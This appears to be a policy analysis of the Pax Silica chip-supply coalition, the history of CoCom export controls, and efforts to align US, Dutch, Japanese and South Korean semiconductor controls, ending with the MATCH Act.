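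Allies in the second tier objected to the limits and to the ranking. The tier included Israel and 17 of the EU's 27 states, including Poland, a NATO member that borders Russia. The rule therefore treated a data centre in Warsaw differently from one in Berlin, although both are in the EU's single market. The Atlantic Council reports that the UAE, India and Singapore resented the idea that Washington had to keep them at least a generation behind. The rule mainly limited how many chips they could buy, not which generation, but they were right that it was meant to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and the top tier.

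The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department argued that the framework would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them. The administration began negotiating with governments one at a time instead.

The framework lasted four months, too short to show whether caps would have worked. The diplomatic damage was visible immediately, much of it because the US government had ranked friendly countries in public without negotiating and had published no way for second-tier countries to move into the first tier.

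### How Pax Silica grew

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026. India signed in New Delhi on 20 February, according to Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026), and Sweden joined soon afterwards.

*Pax Silica Can It Stop China*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, criticises the unclear criteria for joining and notes that Taiwan and the Netherlands took part only as guests, while Germany was absent. Helberg did give one political criterion, that members be "fundamentally aligned with the United States on broader geopolitical issues". This was hard for the EU to meet while it was resisting American threats to take over Greenland. Julia Hess, of the Berlin think tank Interface,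 told Science|Business that the United States was also pressing the EU to relax its regulation as a condition of joining.

The Dutch government at first declined repeated American invitations to join Pax Silica. In June, the Netherlands and the EU both joined, after resistance from France. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature of 25 June as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. The Commission had just adopted measures with that aim, so it promised more independence and joined an American-led supply chain in the same month.

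The Commission signed at a Washington summit that added more members than any other event. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten for the whole week. *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, puts the total at 24 countries. The latest full count is 25 signatories in August 2026, from *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The difference between 24 and 25 may be the EU, which is a signatory but not a country.

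The declaration creates no observer status, so observers cannot be counted exactly. Taiwan is the important case. CEPA calls it a guest participant, and the Atlantic Council calls it a non-signatory partner.

### What the members have promised

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short, and most of it does not commit the signatories to any action. They "affirm", "recognize", "believe" and "encourage". Their strongest commitments are that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and that they "intend" to take complementary actions "as appropriate" against practices such as dumping. They call it important to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which leaves each government with the policy it already has. The declaration sets no budget, deadline or voting rule, creates no secretariat, and includes no procedure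 for admitting or expelling members. It does not contain the words "China", "export control", "democracy" or "human rights".

At a briefing in December 2025, Helberg gave few details of members' obligations beyond sharing information. When an Australian journalist asked whether members would have to limit exports to China, he did not answer directly. Hess concluded that the pact was largely symbolic and that any investments would take five to ten years to produce results. A month after the briefing, Helberg told the Hudson Institute that members expected to discuss a common definition of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, as well as measures against dumping, but he conceded that there was "still a long ways to go".

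The declaration's vagueness served a purpose. India, the EU and Kazakhstan were unlikely to sign a single text that required them to match American export controls. A loose declaration can bring together governments that may later agree to stricter terms. But the founders still have to negotiate those terms, and they cannot fairly claim that the newcomers accepted them by joining.

In the same week of June 2026, the State Department published a separate AI Opportunity Statement with 35 signatories. The signatories favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex. A country can sign it without joining Pax Silica, and at least ten have done so. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes signing as symbolic agreement on a "common purpose" with the United States.

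A smaller group of ten governments then signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026, at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption of advanced AI, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that they imposed no immediate trade restrictions. China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the group an "exclusive small circle".

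These ten countries were the first to sign the original declaration. Neither democracy nor control of a chokepoint explains the list, which includes two Gulf monarchies and omits the Netherlands, the only source of EUV machines. Five of the ten (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in the second tier of the AI Diffusion Framework less than two years earlier.

Pax Silica therefore now has its own tiers, with ten governments in the inner group, about 25 that have signed the declaration and 35 that have signed the statement. These tiers have caused much less offence than the framework did, because governments chose to sign each text and being in the outer group has not so far reduced any government's access to chips. If the working group on technology security starts to decide who may buy what, the governments outside it will have the same complaint that Poland had.

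### Money announced and money spent

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Before such money is spent, Congress has to appropriate it, the department has to commit it to a recipient, and the Treasury has to pay it out. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) examined public records and could not establish how much of the $250 million had passed any of these stages.

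The department also offered up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", a system that would use cryptography and AI to verify cargo, starting in Panama. It announced the competition on 12 August and closed applications on 20 August. The public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as zero, which may be a clerical error. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm a winner, a commitment of funds or the start of any work.

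Even if the department spends all $250 million, it will not pay for much industry. The fund would cover at most 2.5 per cent of a chip factory at the price CNAS estimated in 2020. It could do more for minerals, because a small refinery costs far less. Helberg never planned to build the supply chain with public money. He told the Hudson Institute that the private sector was "in the driver's seat". Companies and sovereign wealth funds may invest large sums, but they will expect a return, and they would probably have made some of those investments without a declaration.

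### The UAE and Qatar

Both Gulf members offer energy and capital, and Qatar also normally supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling. Both countries have hereditary rulers whom voters cannot remove.

The main objection to letting the UAE help write rules is its record on surveillance. In 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and foreign officials. A coalition that wants to restrict such practices would be asking the UAE to accept limits on its own conduct.

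Outsiders have, however, already changed the UAE's ties to China. G42, the country's leading AI company, used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology firms. Under American pressure it agreed to remove the equipment and said it had sold the shares, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The terms of that single investment achieved more than the Pax Silica Declaration requires, but they left the UAE government free to keep its other links with China.

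The UAE and Qatar have also been adversaries. From June 2017 to January 2021, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Egypt closed their land, sea and air links to Qatar. The coalition against economic coercion therefore includes one member that recently coerced another, and its declaration provides no way to settle such a dispute.

These concerns justify conditions on who operates each data centre and who may inspect the chips, for example, but not a refusal of Gulf money or electricity. They also justify keeping sensitive intelligence in a smaller group. The San Francisco Declaration instead gives both governments a place at the start of the work on technology security.

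### Kazakhstan and the letter on "duplicative" initiatives

Kazakhstan became the first Central Asian member in June 2026. According to The Times of Central Asia, it is valuable because it mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and produces copper, titanium, beryllium and tantalum. Eurasian Resources Group also plans to make 15 tonnes of gallium a year there. China dominates gallium production so thoroughly that the company expects this modest amount to make Kazakhstan the world's second-largest producer.

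Kazakhstan does not meet Helberg's condition of fundamental alignment with the United States. Its official policy is to keep useful relations with all the competing powers, and it borders both Russia and China. On 16 July, about three weeks after the Washington summit, Kazakhstan and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

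WAICO is more formal than Pax Silica. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes its founding agreement as a treaty, and *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that it will be an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. Its broad stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (AsiaOne, 2026). China, too, has recruited without regard to political system, as the membership of Brazil and Indonesia, both democracies, shows.

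On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to the Reuters text in The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, the draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It called a signature on the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment and ruled out "membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not name China. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not learn when the department planned to send it.

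The argument for exclusivity is about trust. A US official quoted in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) doubted that a country could be a credible partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. A government in both groups could take investment from each side and pass information between them.

However, the letter has a weak legal basis. At least ten of its addressees never signed the declaration it relies on, and the declaration doesn't ban signatories from joining other bodies. The drafters also did not identify any obligation under WAICO that would conflict with Pax Silica. The Times of Central Asia suggests it would be more useful to find out what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether that affects any particular Pax Silica project. Rules against sharing controlled technology or letting Chinese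 companies run a jointly funded refinery would address the real danger without forcing a choice between the two sides.

There is no public evidence that Washington has sent the letter. The State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents", and a week after the leak it had not publicly adopted the position. According to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*, Kazakhstan was still in both groups and under American pressure on 13 September. Five days later the US consul general said relations had never been stronger, as reported in Kemelova's *‘Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,’ US Consul General Says* (2026). No announcement followed that Kazakhstan had left either group or that Washington had expelled it. Kazakhstan's absence from the San Francisco Declaration proves little, since the other countries that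 joined after India did not sign it either.

Washington would gain little from carrying out its threat to exclude Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan would lose access to shared investment opportunities, but there is no record yet of the Pax Silica Fund paying out any money. The United States would be quarrelling with a country that supplies more than a quarter of its reactor uranium. It would also set a rule for the roughly 130 members of the United Nations that have signed neither the AI Opportunity Statement nor the WAICO agreement, many of which would rather deal with both sides.

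The coalition would have to offer benefits that members would hate to lose to make exclusivity worth accepting. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges With Pax Silica* suggests that Southeast Asian countries could, if they bargained together, demand investment in mineral processing as well as mining, technology transfers to new industrial zones, and advance notice before Washington restricts their access to frontier models. Winning such terms would give a government a reason to turn down a rival offer.

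## Agreeing what to withhold: the lessons of CoCom

No text signed by Pax Silica's members obliges them to withhold anything from China. The longest attempt by allies to withhold technology together was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its partners used to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc and China from 1950 to 1994. Supporters of joint controls on AI chips often cite CoCom as a model, while critics cite it as a warning.

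CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. By 1989 it had 17, including Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It had no treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the US Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. The members kept CoCom's work secret, partly because publicity at home might have forced some governments to withdraw. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) puts CoCom's permanent staff at about a dozen people and its annual budget at roughly $500,000.

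### From list to licence

CoCom kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list of dual-use goods such as jet engines and computers. Members rarely argued about weapons or reactors. Most disputes were about the industrial list, which had three grades: goods under embargo, those that members could sell in limited quantities, and those they could sell if they monitored the buyer's use and reported the sale. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 118 by July 1958.

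If the United States wanted to add a new type of computer to CoCom's control list in 1979, American technical groups first assessed who could make it inside and outside the Soviet bloc, what military uses it had, and whether Soviet engineers could copy it. The State Department then submitted a proposal at least four months before the next list review. Other members made counterproposals, and the delegations negotiated in two rounds. Any member could keep the computer off the list. If all agreed, the new list took effect after 60 days.

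A company that wanted to sell the listed computer to, say, a Soviet bank now needed an exception. It applied to its own government, which could refuse or send the request to Paris, where delegates met every week. They had 18 days to answer, plus an automatic two-week extension, and a single objection would stop the sale. Approval covered that one sale, and the buyer signed a statement about how it would use the machine. An American official told the Office of Technology Assessment that "it makes us feel good" to receive these statements, but admitted that they might do little.

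Members seldom refused requests for exceptions. In 1977 they considered 1,087 and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. American companies were also among the most eager applicants, because they led the world in computers. Computers made up 63 per cent of the value of exceptions approved that year. A government could go ahead after a refusal by declaring a national interest, but this happened only about a dozen times in 30 years. More often, governments did not submit awkward cases.

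Washington also had its own, longer list, which caused much of the ill feeling. In July 1978 President Carter denied the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer for the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision the following April, but a French company won the contract.

CoCom's unanimity rule had a drawback that its designers may not have foreseen. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a chapter of their 1987 report *Balancing the National Interest*, accepts that every member should have to agree before an item goes on the control list. But members also needed unanimity to take an item off, so one government could keep a control that the others no longer believed in, and the others could respond by not enforcing it. The members argued for ten years about which computers to control before agreeing, in the mid-1980s,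 to lift controls on the less powerful ones.

Enforcement depended entirely on national law, which was sometimes very weak. In 1969 a Tokyo court ruled that Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had no power to block exports for strategic reasons. MITI carried on blocking them, and Japanese companies rarely objected.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, delivered eight large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Four could move along nine axes at once, which suited them to carving the complex curves of ship propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computerised controls. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, so a Japanese trading company described the machines as simpler lathes in its application to Japan's trade ministry, MITI. Officials there did not notice the false description.

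An informant at the trading company told the US government about the sale, and the US raised it with Japan in March 1987. CoCom had no inspectors who could have found it. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), Toshiba had turned Soviet buyers away until it learned that French companies were selling them similar equipment.

The Pentagon concluded that the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Duncan Hunter, a member of Congress, said they had halved the range at which American submarines could detect Soviet ones, and that the United States would need 30 new submarines, costing $30 billion, to compensate. The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole change to these machines, because the Soviet navy was already putting quieter submarines to sea in the late 1970s. Norwegian police also found that French machines with Kongsberg controls had reached the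 same shipyard by 1976. Engines and pumps make noise too. The sale probably helped the Soviet navy, but the public evidence does not show how much.

A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned. Congress went much further, banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barring the US government from buying from their parent companies.

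Japan then strengthened its export controls. A report from about 1990 by the Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm, describes a new law that let MITI restrict exports to protect international security, raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, and made attempted violations a crime. MITI increased its export-control staff from 40 to 103 within about a year, and some 2,200 companies set up internal checks. CoCom's members met in January 1988 to restore confidence. They combined stricter enforcement with controls on fewer products, according to the headline *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*.

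### What the controls cost and achieved

The National Academies' report had encouraged people who wanted looser controls. The Toshiba scandal broke the same year, and Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that it took away much of their momentum.

The report contains the best-known estimate of what controls cost. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, consultants put the direct loss to the American economy at $9.3 billion in 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reports that they put the wider losses at 188,000 jobs and $17.1 billion of output, about 0.4 per cent of the economy.

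These figures mostly measure what the United States lost by being stricter than its allies, not the cost of CoCom itself, because the consultants compared the existing rules with an imagined system in which every member ran the same controls. Of the $9.3 billion, $5.9 billion came from lost sales to other Western countries and only $1.4 billion from lost sales to the Soviet bloc. The Academies' panel did not base its findings on the estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* adds that lost sales usually overstate the economic loss, which makes sense because workers and capital can move to other production.

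A smaller study for the panel is more convincing because the rules changed twice within a year. In April 1984 the US government dropped the licence requirement for about half the categories of analytic instruments that had needed one, and by the third quarter exports were about 7 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. It reimposed many of the controls eight months after lifting them, and by the third quarter of 1985 exports were 12 per cent lower than they would have been without the controls.

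The benefits are harder to measure. Soviet documents obtained by French intelligence showed that 70 per cent of the Western items that Soviet agencies targeted and acquired were under some form of control. The documents also showed that the agencies met only about a third of their requirements each year, and Western intelligence estimated that they paid at least twice the market price for illegal purchases. The panel concluded that controls delayed the Soviet Union and raised its costs but rarely stopped it.

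ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* argues that CoCom worked in practice, despite constant complaints at the time. Lind and Mastanduno give more of the credit to the Soviet economy. Soviet factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods. Some made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Both explanations can be true, because delaying a technology does more damage to a country that is slow to use it once it arrives.

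### Why allies complied, and why they stopped

American aid mattered most at the start. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the region's total trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, though Washington never carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, but the members stayed in CoCom for another four decades.

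Mastanduno wrote a history of CoCom, *Economic Containment* (1992). In their 2025 article, he and Lind emphasise the threat that the members shared. They belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba kept reminding them of the danger of war. American restraint also helped. In the later 1950s and 1960s, Washington generally accepted the shorter lists its allies wanted, and CoCom worked reasonably well. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments told the companies to honour their contracts.

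CoCom membership also had benefits that had little to do with the United States. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that Japan could cite the CoCom list as a reason to refuse when China or the Soviet Union pressed it to sell ships or machinery of military value.

When the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom lost its main target, and its members wanted to trade with Russia and bring it into their institutions. They dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participants, including Russia and India but not China. They keep a common control list and exchange information about exports, but they name no target countries, and each government decides for itself what to sell.

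In CoCom, any member could block another member's sale. No Wassenaar participant can do that, but any one of them can hold up changes to the control list, as Russia has done. EUV machines are on the list, but the Dutch ban on selling them to China is a national decision that the arrangement does not require.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

The shared threat is weaker than it was during the Cold War. Lind and Mastanduno point out that China poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands or Germany, while South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking it. Japan, which has a territorial dispute with China, is closer to the American view.

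Trade is the largest difference between the CoCom era and today. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Controls on a short list of chips and machines would directly affect only a small part of that trade, but China can retaliate by withholding minerals that other industries need. *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026), published in the SAIS Observer, a student newspaper at Johns Hopkins University, calls this a "mutual stranglehold".

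American aid has ended, but the security guarantees remain for Japan, South Korea and the NATO allies. Washington can also enforce its export rules abroad more effectively than before. In the 1980s foreign companies often ignored its rules on re-exporting American goods, and the National Academies found that only about 10 per cent of re-export applications came from companies without American owners. A chip factory that depends on American tools cannot ignore the foreign direct product rule so easily.

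Governments have less control over the technology than they did in CoCom's time. In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made. Private cloud companies now buy most AI chips, and Chinese developers can rent computing power abroad without importing anything. CoCom had a similar problem with know-how. When the United States tried to control designs and manufacturing methods, other members said their laws covered only equipment. But there are fewer suppliers now. European officials said in 1979 that the Soviet Union could always buy an equivalent elsewhere, but no other supplier sells an equivalent to today's EUV machines.

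CoCom's procedures would be far too slow for AI chips. After the United States set performance limits in October 2022, Nvidia sold China chips designed to fall below them, and the US government took a year to tighten the rules. But rapid change also hurts the country denied new products. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western factory, Western companies had moved on to newer technology.

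China is much better than the Soviet Union was at using foreign technology. Lind and Mastanduno note that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines, and suggest that controls may even speed up Chinese innovation. For AI processors, Epoch AI's production forecasts for Huawei give little support to that suggestion.

### Proposals for a new CoCom

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Kevin Wolf, a former US Commerce Department official, and the researcher Emily Weinstein called for "CoCom's daughter", a group of techno-democracies that would control exports to Russia, China and other authoritarian states, punish human rights abuses and protect supply chains. More proposals followed the American chip rules of that October, including *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Bhandari (2024), in *COCOM 2.0*, explored how a regime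 modelled on CoCom could help American allies and technology companies find common ground. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* proposes a new CoCom with effective enforcement, which the original never had.

Lind and Mastanduno oppose a formal regime. They argue that it would make governments choose publicly between the United States and China, that South Korea might refuse, and that Washington might then impose sanctions on a country it needs. They also expect American politicians to use it for aims that have little to do with military technology. China-US Focus also questions whether the idea is feasible given China's place in world trade.

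These objections are strong against Wolf and Weinstein's version, which adds human rights and supply chains to a task that CoCom's members already found hard. They are weaker against an informal agreement among the few governments that control chipmaking chokepoints. Lind and Mastanduno themselves note that Chinese companies had time to stockpile DUV machines because Washington announced controls before its partners did. These governments could prevent that by agreeing on a common starting date, which needs no treaty.

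In 1987 the National Academies suggested two more rules that would suit a small group. Members would need unanimity to add an item but not to remove one, and some items would lapse unless members agreed to renew them. Deciding what to offer governments whose companies lose sales is harder. The SAIS Observer argues that the United States has less to offer than it had in CoCom's early years and now prefers one-off deals to lasting cooperation.

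## Aligning chip controls with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

Few governments control the suppliers of chipmaking machines, so the United States and its allies do not need a new CoCom to keep those machines from China. These governments need matching rules, however, and they write them under very different laws.

Coalition members need the same list of controlled items, or a Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy a DUV machine from ASML will go to Nikon. But a list covers only what officials thought of, so members also have to restrict particular buyers, such as the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and particular end uses, such as making advanced chips. Otherwise SMIC can fill a factory with tools that fall just below the listed limits. Members also need the same policy on servicing, because the machines already in China need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers.

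*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) describes two cases that show how quickly companies find gaps in export controls. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and some other chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal because Japan had nothing like the American foreign direct product rule. In the second case, TSMC officially stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 but went on making chips for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found parts made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip.

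### What allied law allows

The US government can restrict exports by item, buyer and end use, and can also restrict services. Its Entity List names companies that cannot receive American goods without a licence. Since October 2022, the government has also required a licence for almost anything that will help make advanced chips in China. Americans who support that work need a licence too, even if they handle only foreign goods.

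The allies' export control powers are narrower than those of the United States, and most of their powers over unlisted items concern weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The table shows these powers as of March 2025, as Allen and Goldston describe them.

| Government | Items outside the international lists | Named buyers | End uses | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, including many foreign-made items | Entity List, on broad security grounds | WMD; advanced chip production in China | WMD; support for advanced chip production in China |
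| European Union | Cannot impose them for chip technology, but member states can | None, except through sanctions | WMD, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
| Netherlands | Yes, for public security or human rights | None, except through EU sanctions | Same as the EU | Same as the EU |
| Japan | Yes, for international peace and security | List limited to WMD and some military uses | WMD | WMD |
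| South Korea | Possibly, since August 2024, if partners control the item too | List based on UN sanctions | WMD | WMD |
| Taiwan | Yes, with 12 categories of chipmaking equipment restricted for China | Its own entity list | WMD | None in export law |

The Netherlands and Japan can impose export controls without agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block additions to the control lists, and both have done so. In 2023, the Dutch government restricted exports of chipmaking equipment under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets member states control unlisted items for reasons of public security. Japan used Article 48 of its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act the same year. France, Germany, Italy and Spain have also adopted national controls.

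Most items on allies' export control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, where adding an item can take up to three years. South Korea's law used to tie its list to the international regimes, but an August 2024 amendment added "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which probably allows Seoul to copy controls that a smaller group has agreed on.

The powers that the Netherlands and Japan lack are mainly those over buyers and end uses. When a company applies to export a listed machine, Dutch officials can consider the buyer and refuse a sale to SMIC. But they cannot block the sale of an unlisted machine just because the buyer is SMIC. Taiwan can, and in June 2025 it added SMIC and Huawei to its entity list.

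The Dutch government has more power over servicing than the table suggests. Allen and Goldston report an allegation that it declined to renew ASML's licence to service its systems in China and supply them with spare parts. The government can presumably withhold a licence when the parts or technical data are on the control list, but it is harder to stop an engineer from fixing a machine with unlisted parts and general know-how.

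### From American rules to a partial match

The United States imposed its October 2022 controls on chips and chipmaking tools without its allies. An American official told Reuters at the time that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

The Dutch government had already restricted sales of EUV machines to China in 2019, reportedly after the first Trump administration showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the dangers of such sales. In October 2020 a Dutch defence ministry memo concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day face advanced weapons. The American argument therefore had support inside the Dutch government well before Washington asked for further restrictions.

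In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished understanding on chip controls. The Netherlands and Japan announced their plans in March. Japan's licence requirement for 23 types of equipment took effect in July, and the Dutch measure followed in September, almost eleven months after the American rules.

Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the understanding did not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China, named no Chinese companies, and had no specific controls on goods for China's own makers of chip tools. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore still sell China items and services that their American competitors could not.

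Licensing policy differed too. The US government normally applies a "presumption of denial" to controlled chip sales to China, meaning it refuses a license unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Reuters reported that Japan would not apply this presumption. Japan and the Netherlands also insisted that they were not singling out China, and the Dutch minister responsible called her country's policy "country-neutral".

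The allies expanded their export controls in 2024. In July, Germany restricted some equipment for inspecting and etching silicon wafers, although it had been reluctant when American officials asked it to block shipments of Zeiss optical parts to China. In September, the Netherlands extended its licence requirement to less advanced DUV machines, and Japan restricted some electron microscopes and the technology for a new type of transistor.

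On 2 December 2024 the United States added 140 companies to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to specified chipmaking tools made abroad if they contained any American chip. Chips made anywhere with American machines count as American under the rule, and practically all chips are made with them. Since modern chipmaking tools all contain chips, the US government could now claim authority over almost any tool of the specified kinds.

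The United States exempted tools exported from countries that it judged to have equivalent controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. Within seven weeks, both had announced more restrictions. The Dutch added measuring and testing equipment on 15 January 2025, and Japan proposed 21 more items two days later. The exemption gave both governments a reason to match American controls, but American officials had already been pressing them for months, so the timing does not prove that the exemption caused the new measures.

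### South Korea's plants in China

South Korea did not get the exemption, because Washington decided the country lacked equivalent controls. The new rule covered chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory shipped from South Korea. Seoul could get an exemption later by adopting matching rules, but as of March 2025 it had not done so.

South Korea's government had good reasons to hesitate. Chinese customers bought roughly 60 per cent of the country's chip exports in 2022, worth $66 billion, according to Allen and Goldston, although these customers include companies such as Apple that assemble their products in China. SK Hynix and Samsung also invested more than $20 billion in plants in Dalian and Xi'an in 2020 and 2021.

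Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China with American tools, so they need American permission to bring new tools into their plants there. In October 2022 the US government gave both companies a one-year exemption from its controls, and in 2023 it made the permission open-ended. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw this permission at the end of the year, and it then approved shipments for 2026 only. Washington can now threaten to block shipments every year, but Beijing can threaten the plants too, which makes South Korea less willing to adopt controls in its own name. If the United States restricts Korean exports through its own rule, Seoul can tell China that it had no choice.

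South Korea has been stricter about its own industrial secrets. Korean law requires companies to get government approval before exporting any of 76 "national core technologies". The US Semiconductor Industry Association says Seoul has often used this law to stop transfers to China that would hurt Korean competitiveness. The law could help protect the know-how behind high-bandwidth memory, but it does not restrict sales of ordinary chipmaking tools.

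### What Chinese chipmakers bought

Because the allies announced their controls months before enforcing them, Chinese companies had time to stock up. China imported $2.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2022 and $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

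ASML's sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 (14 per cent of its revenue) to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024 (36 per cent), according to its accounts. The gap between American and Dutch rules explains only part of this growth. ASML was also filling old orders, and many of the machines went to factories making older types of chip, whose production none of the governments wanted to stop.

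The gap mattered most for immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the silicon wafer. SMIC had already used DUV machines to make 7-nanometre chips before the October 2022 rules, but later purchases helped Chinese chipmakers expand. The Netherlands did not require licences for some suitable models until September 2024.

Dutch dependence on China has since fallen. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The most recent figure is about a fifth. Japan depends more on China. Around half of its chipmaking equipment exports went there in the first three quarters of 2024, and Tokyo Electron, its largest toolmaker, earned about two-fifths of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025.

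A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, now threatens these sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts ASML's possible loss at up to $9 billion, which looks like a worst case. ASML's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, or about $37 billion, and a fifth of that is $7.4 billion. Even after strong growth in 2026, a $9 billion loss would be nearly all of its Chinese business, and the bill would probably still allow some sales of older machines and some sales to foreign-owned plants.

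### The MATCH Act, clause by clause

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, introduced by members of both parties in April 2026, would give allies a deadline to match American controls.

The bill covers any chipmaking tool or component that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The original text also covers every immersion DUV machine, along with specialised tools for etching and depositing materials. Nobody could sell these tools to a buyer in China, except for use in existing plants that foreign companies own and run. This exception would protect the Samsung and SK Hynix plants from the bill's new restrictions, but they would still need the permission they need now, and the exception would not cover a new plant.

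Under a separate clause, certain Chinese factories could not receive any item subject to US export rules, even if it is not on a control list. The clause covers factories that make advanced chips and those belonging to SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or any Chinese maker of chip tools, as well as many of their partners.

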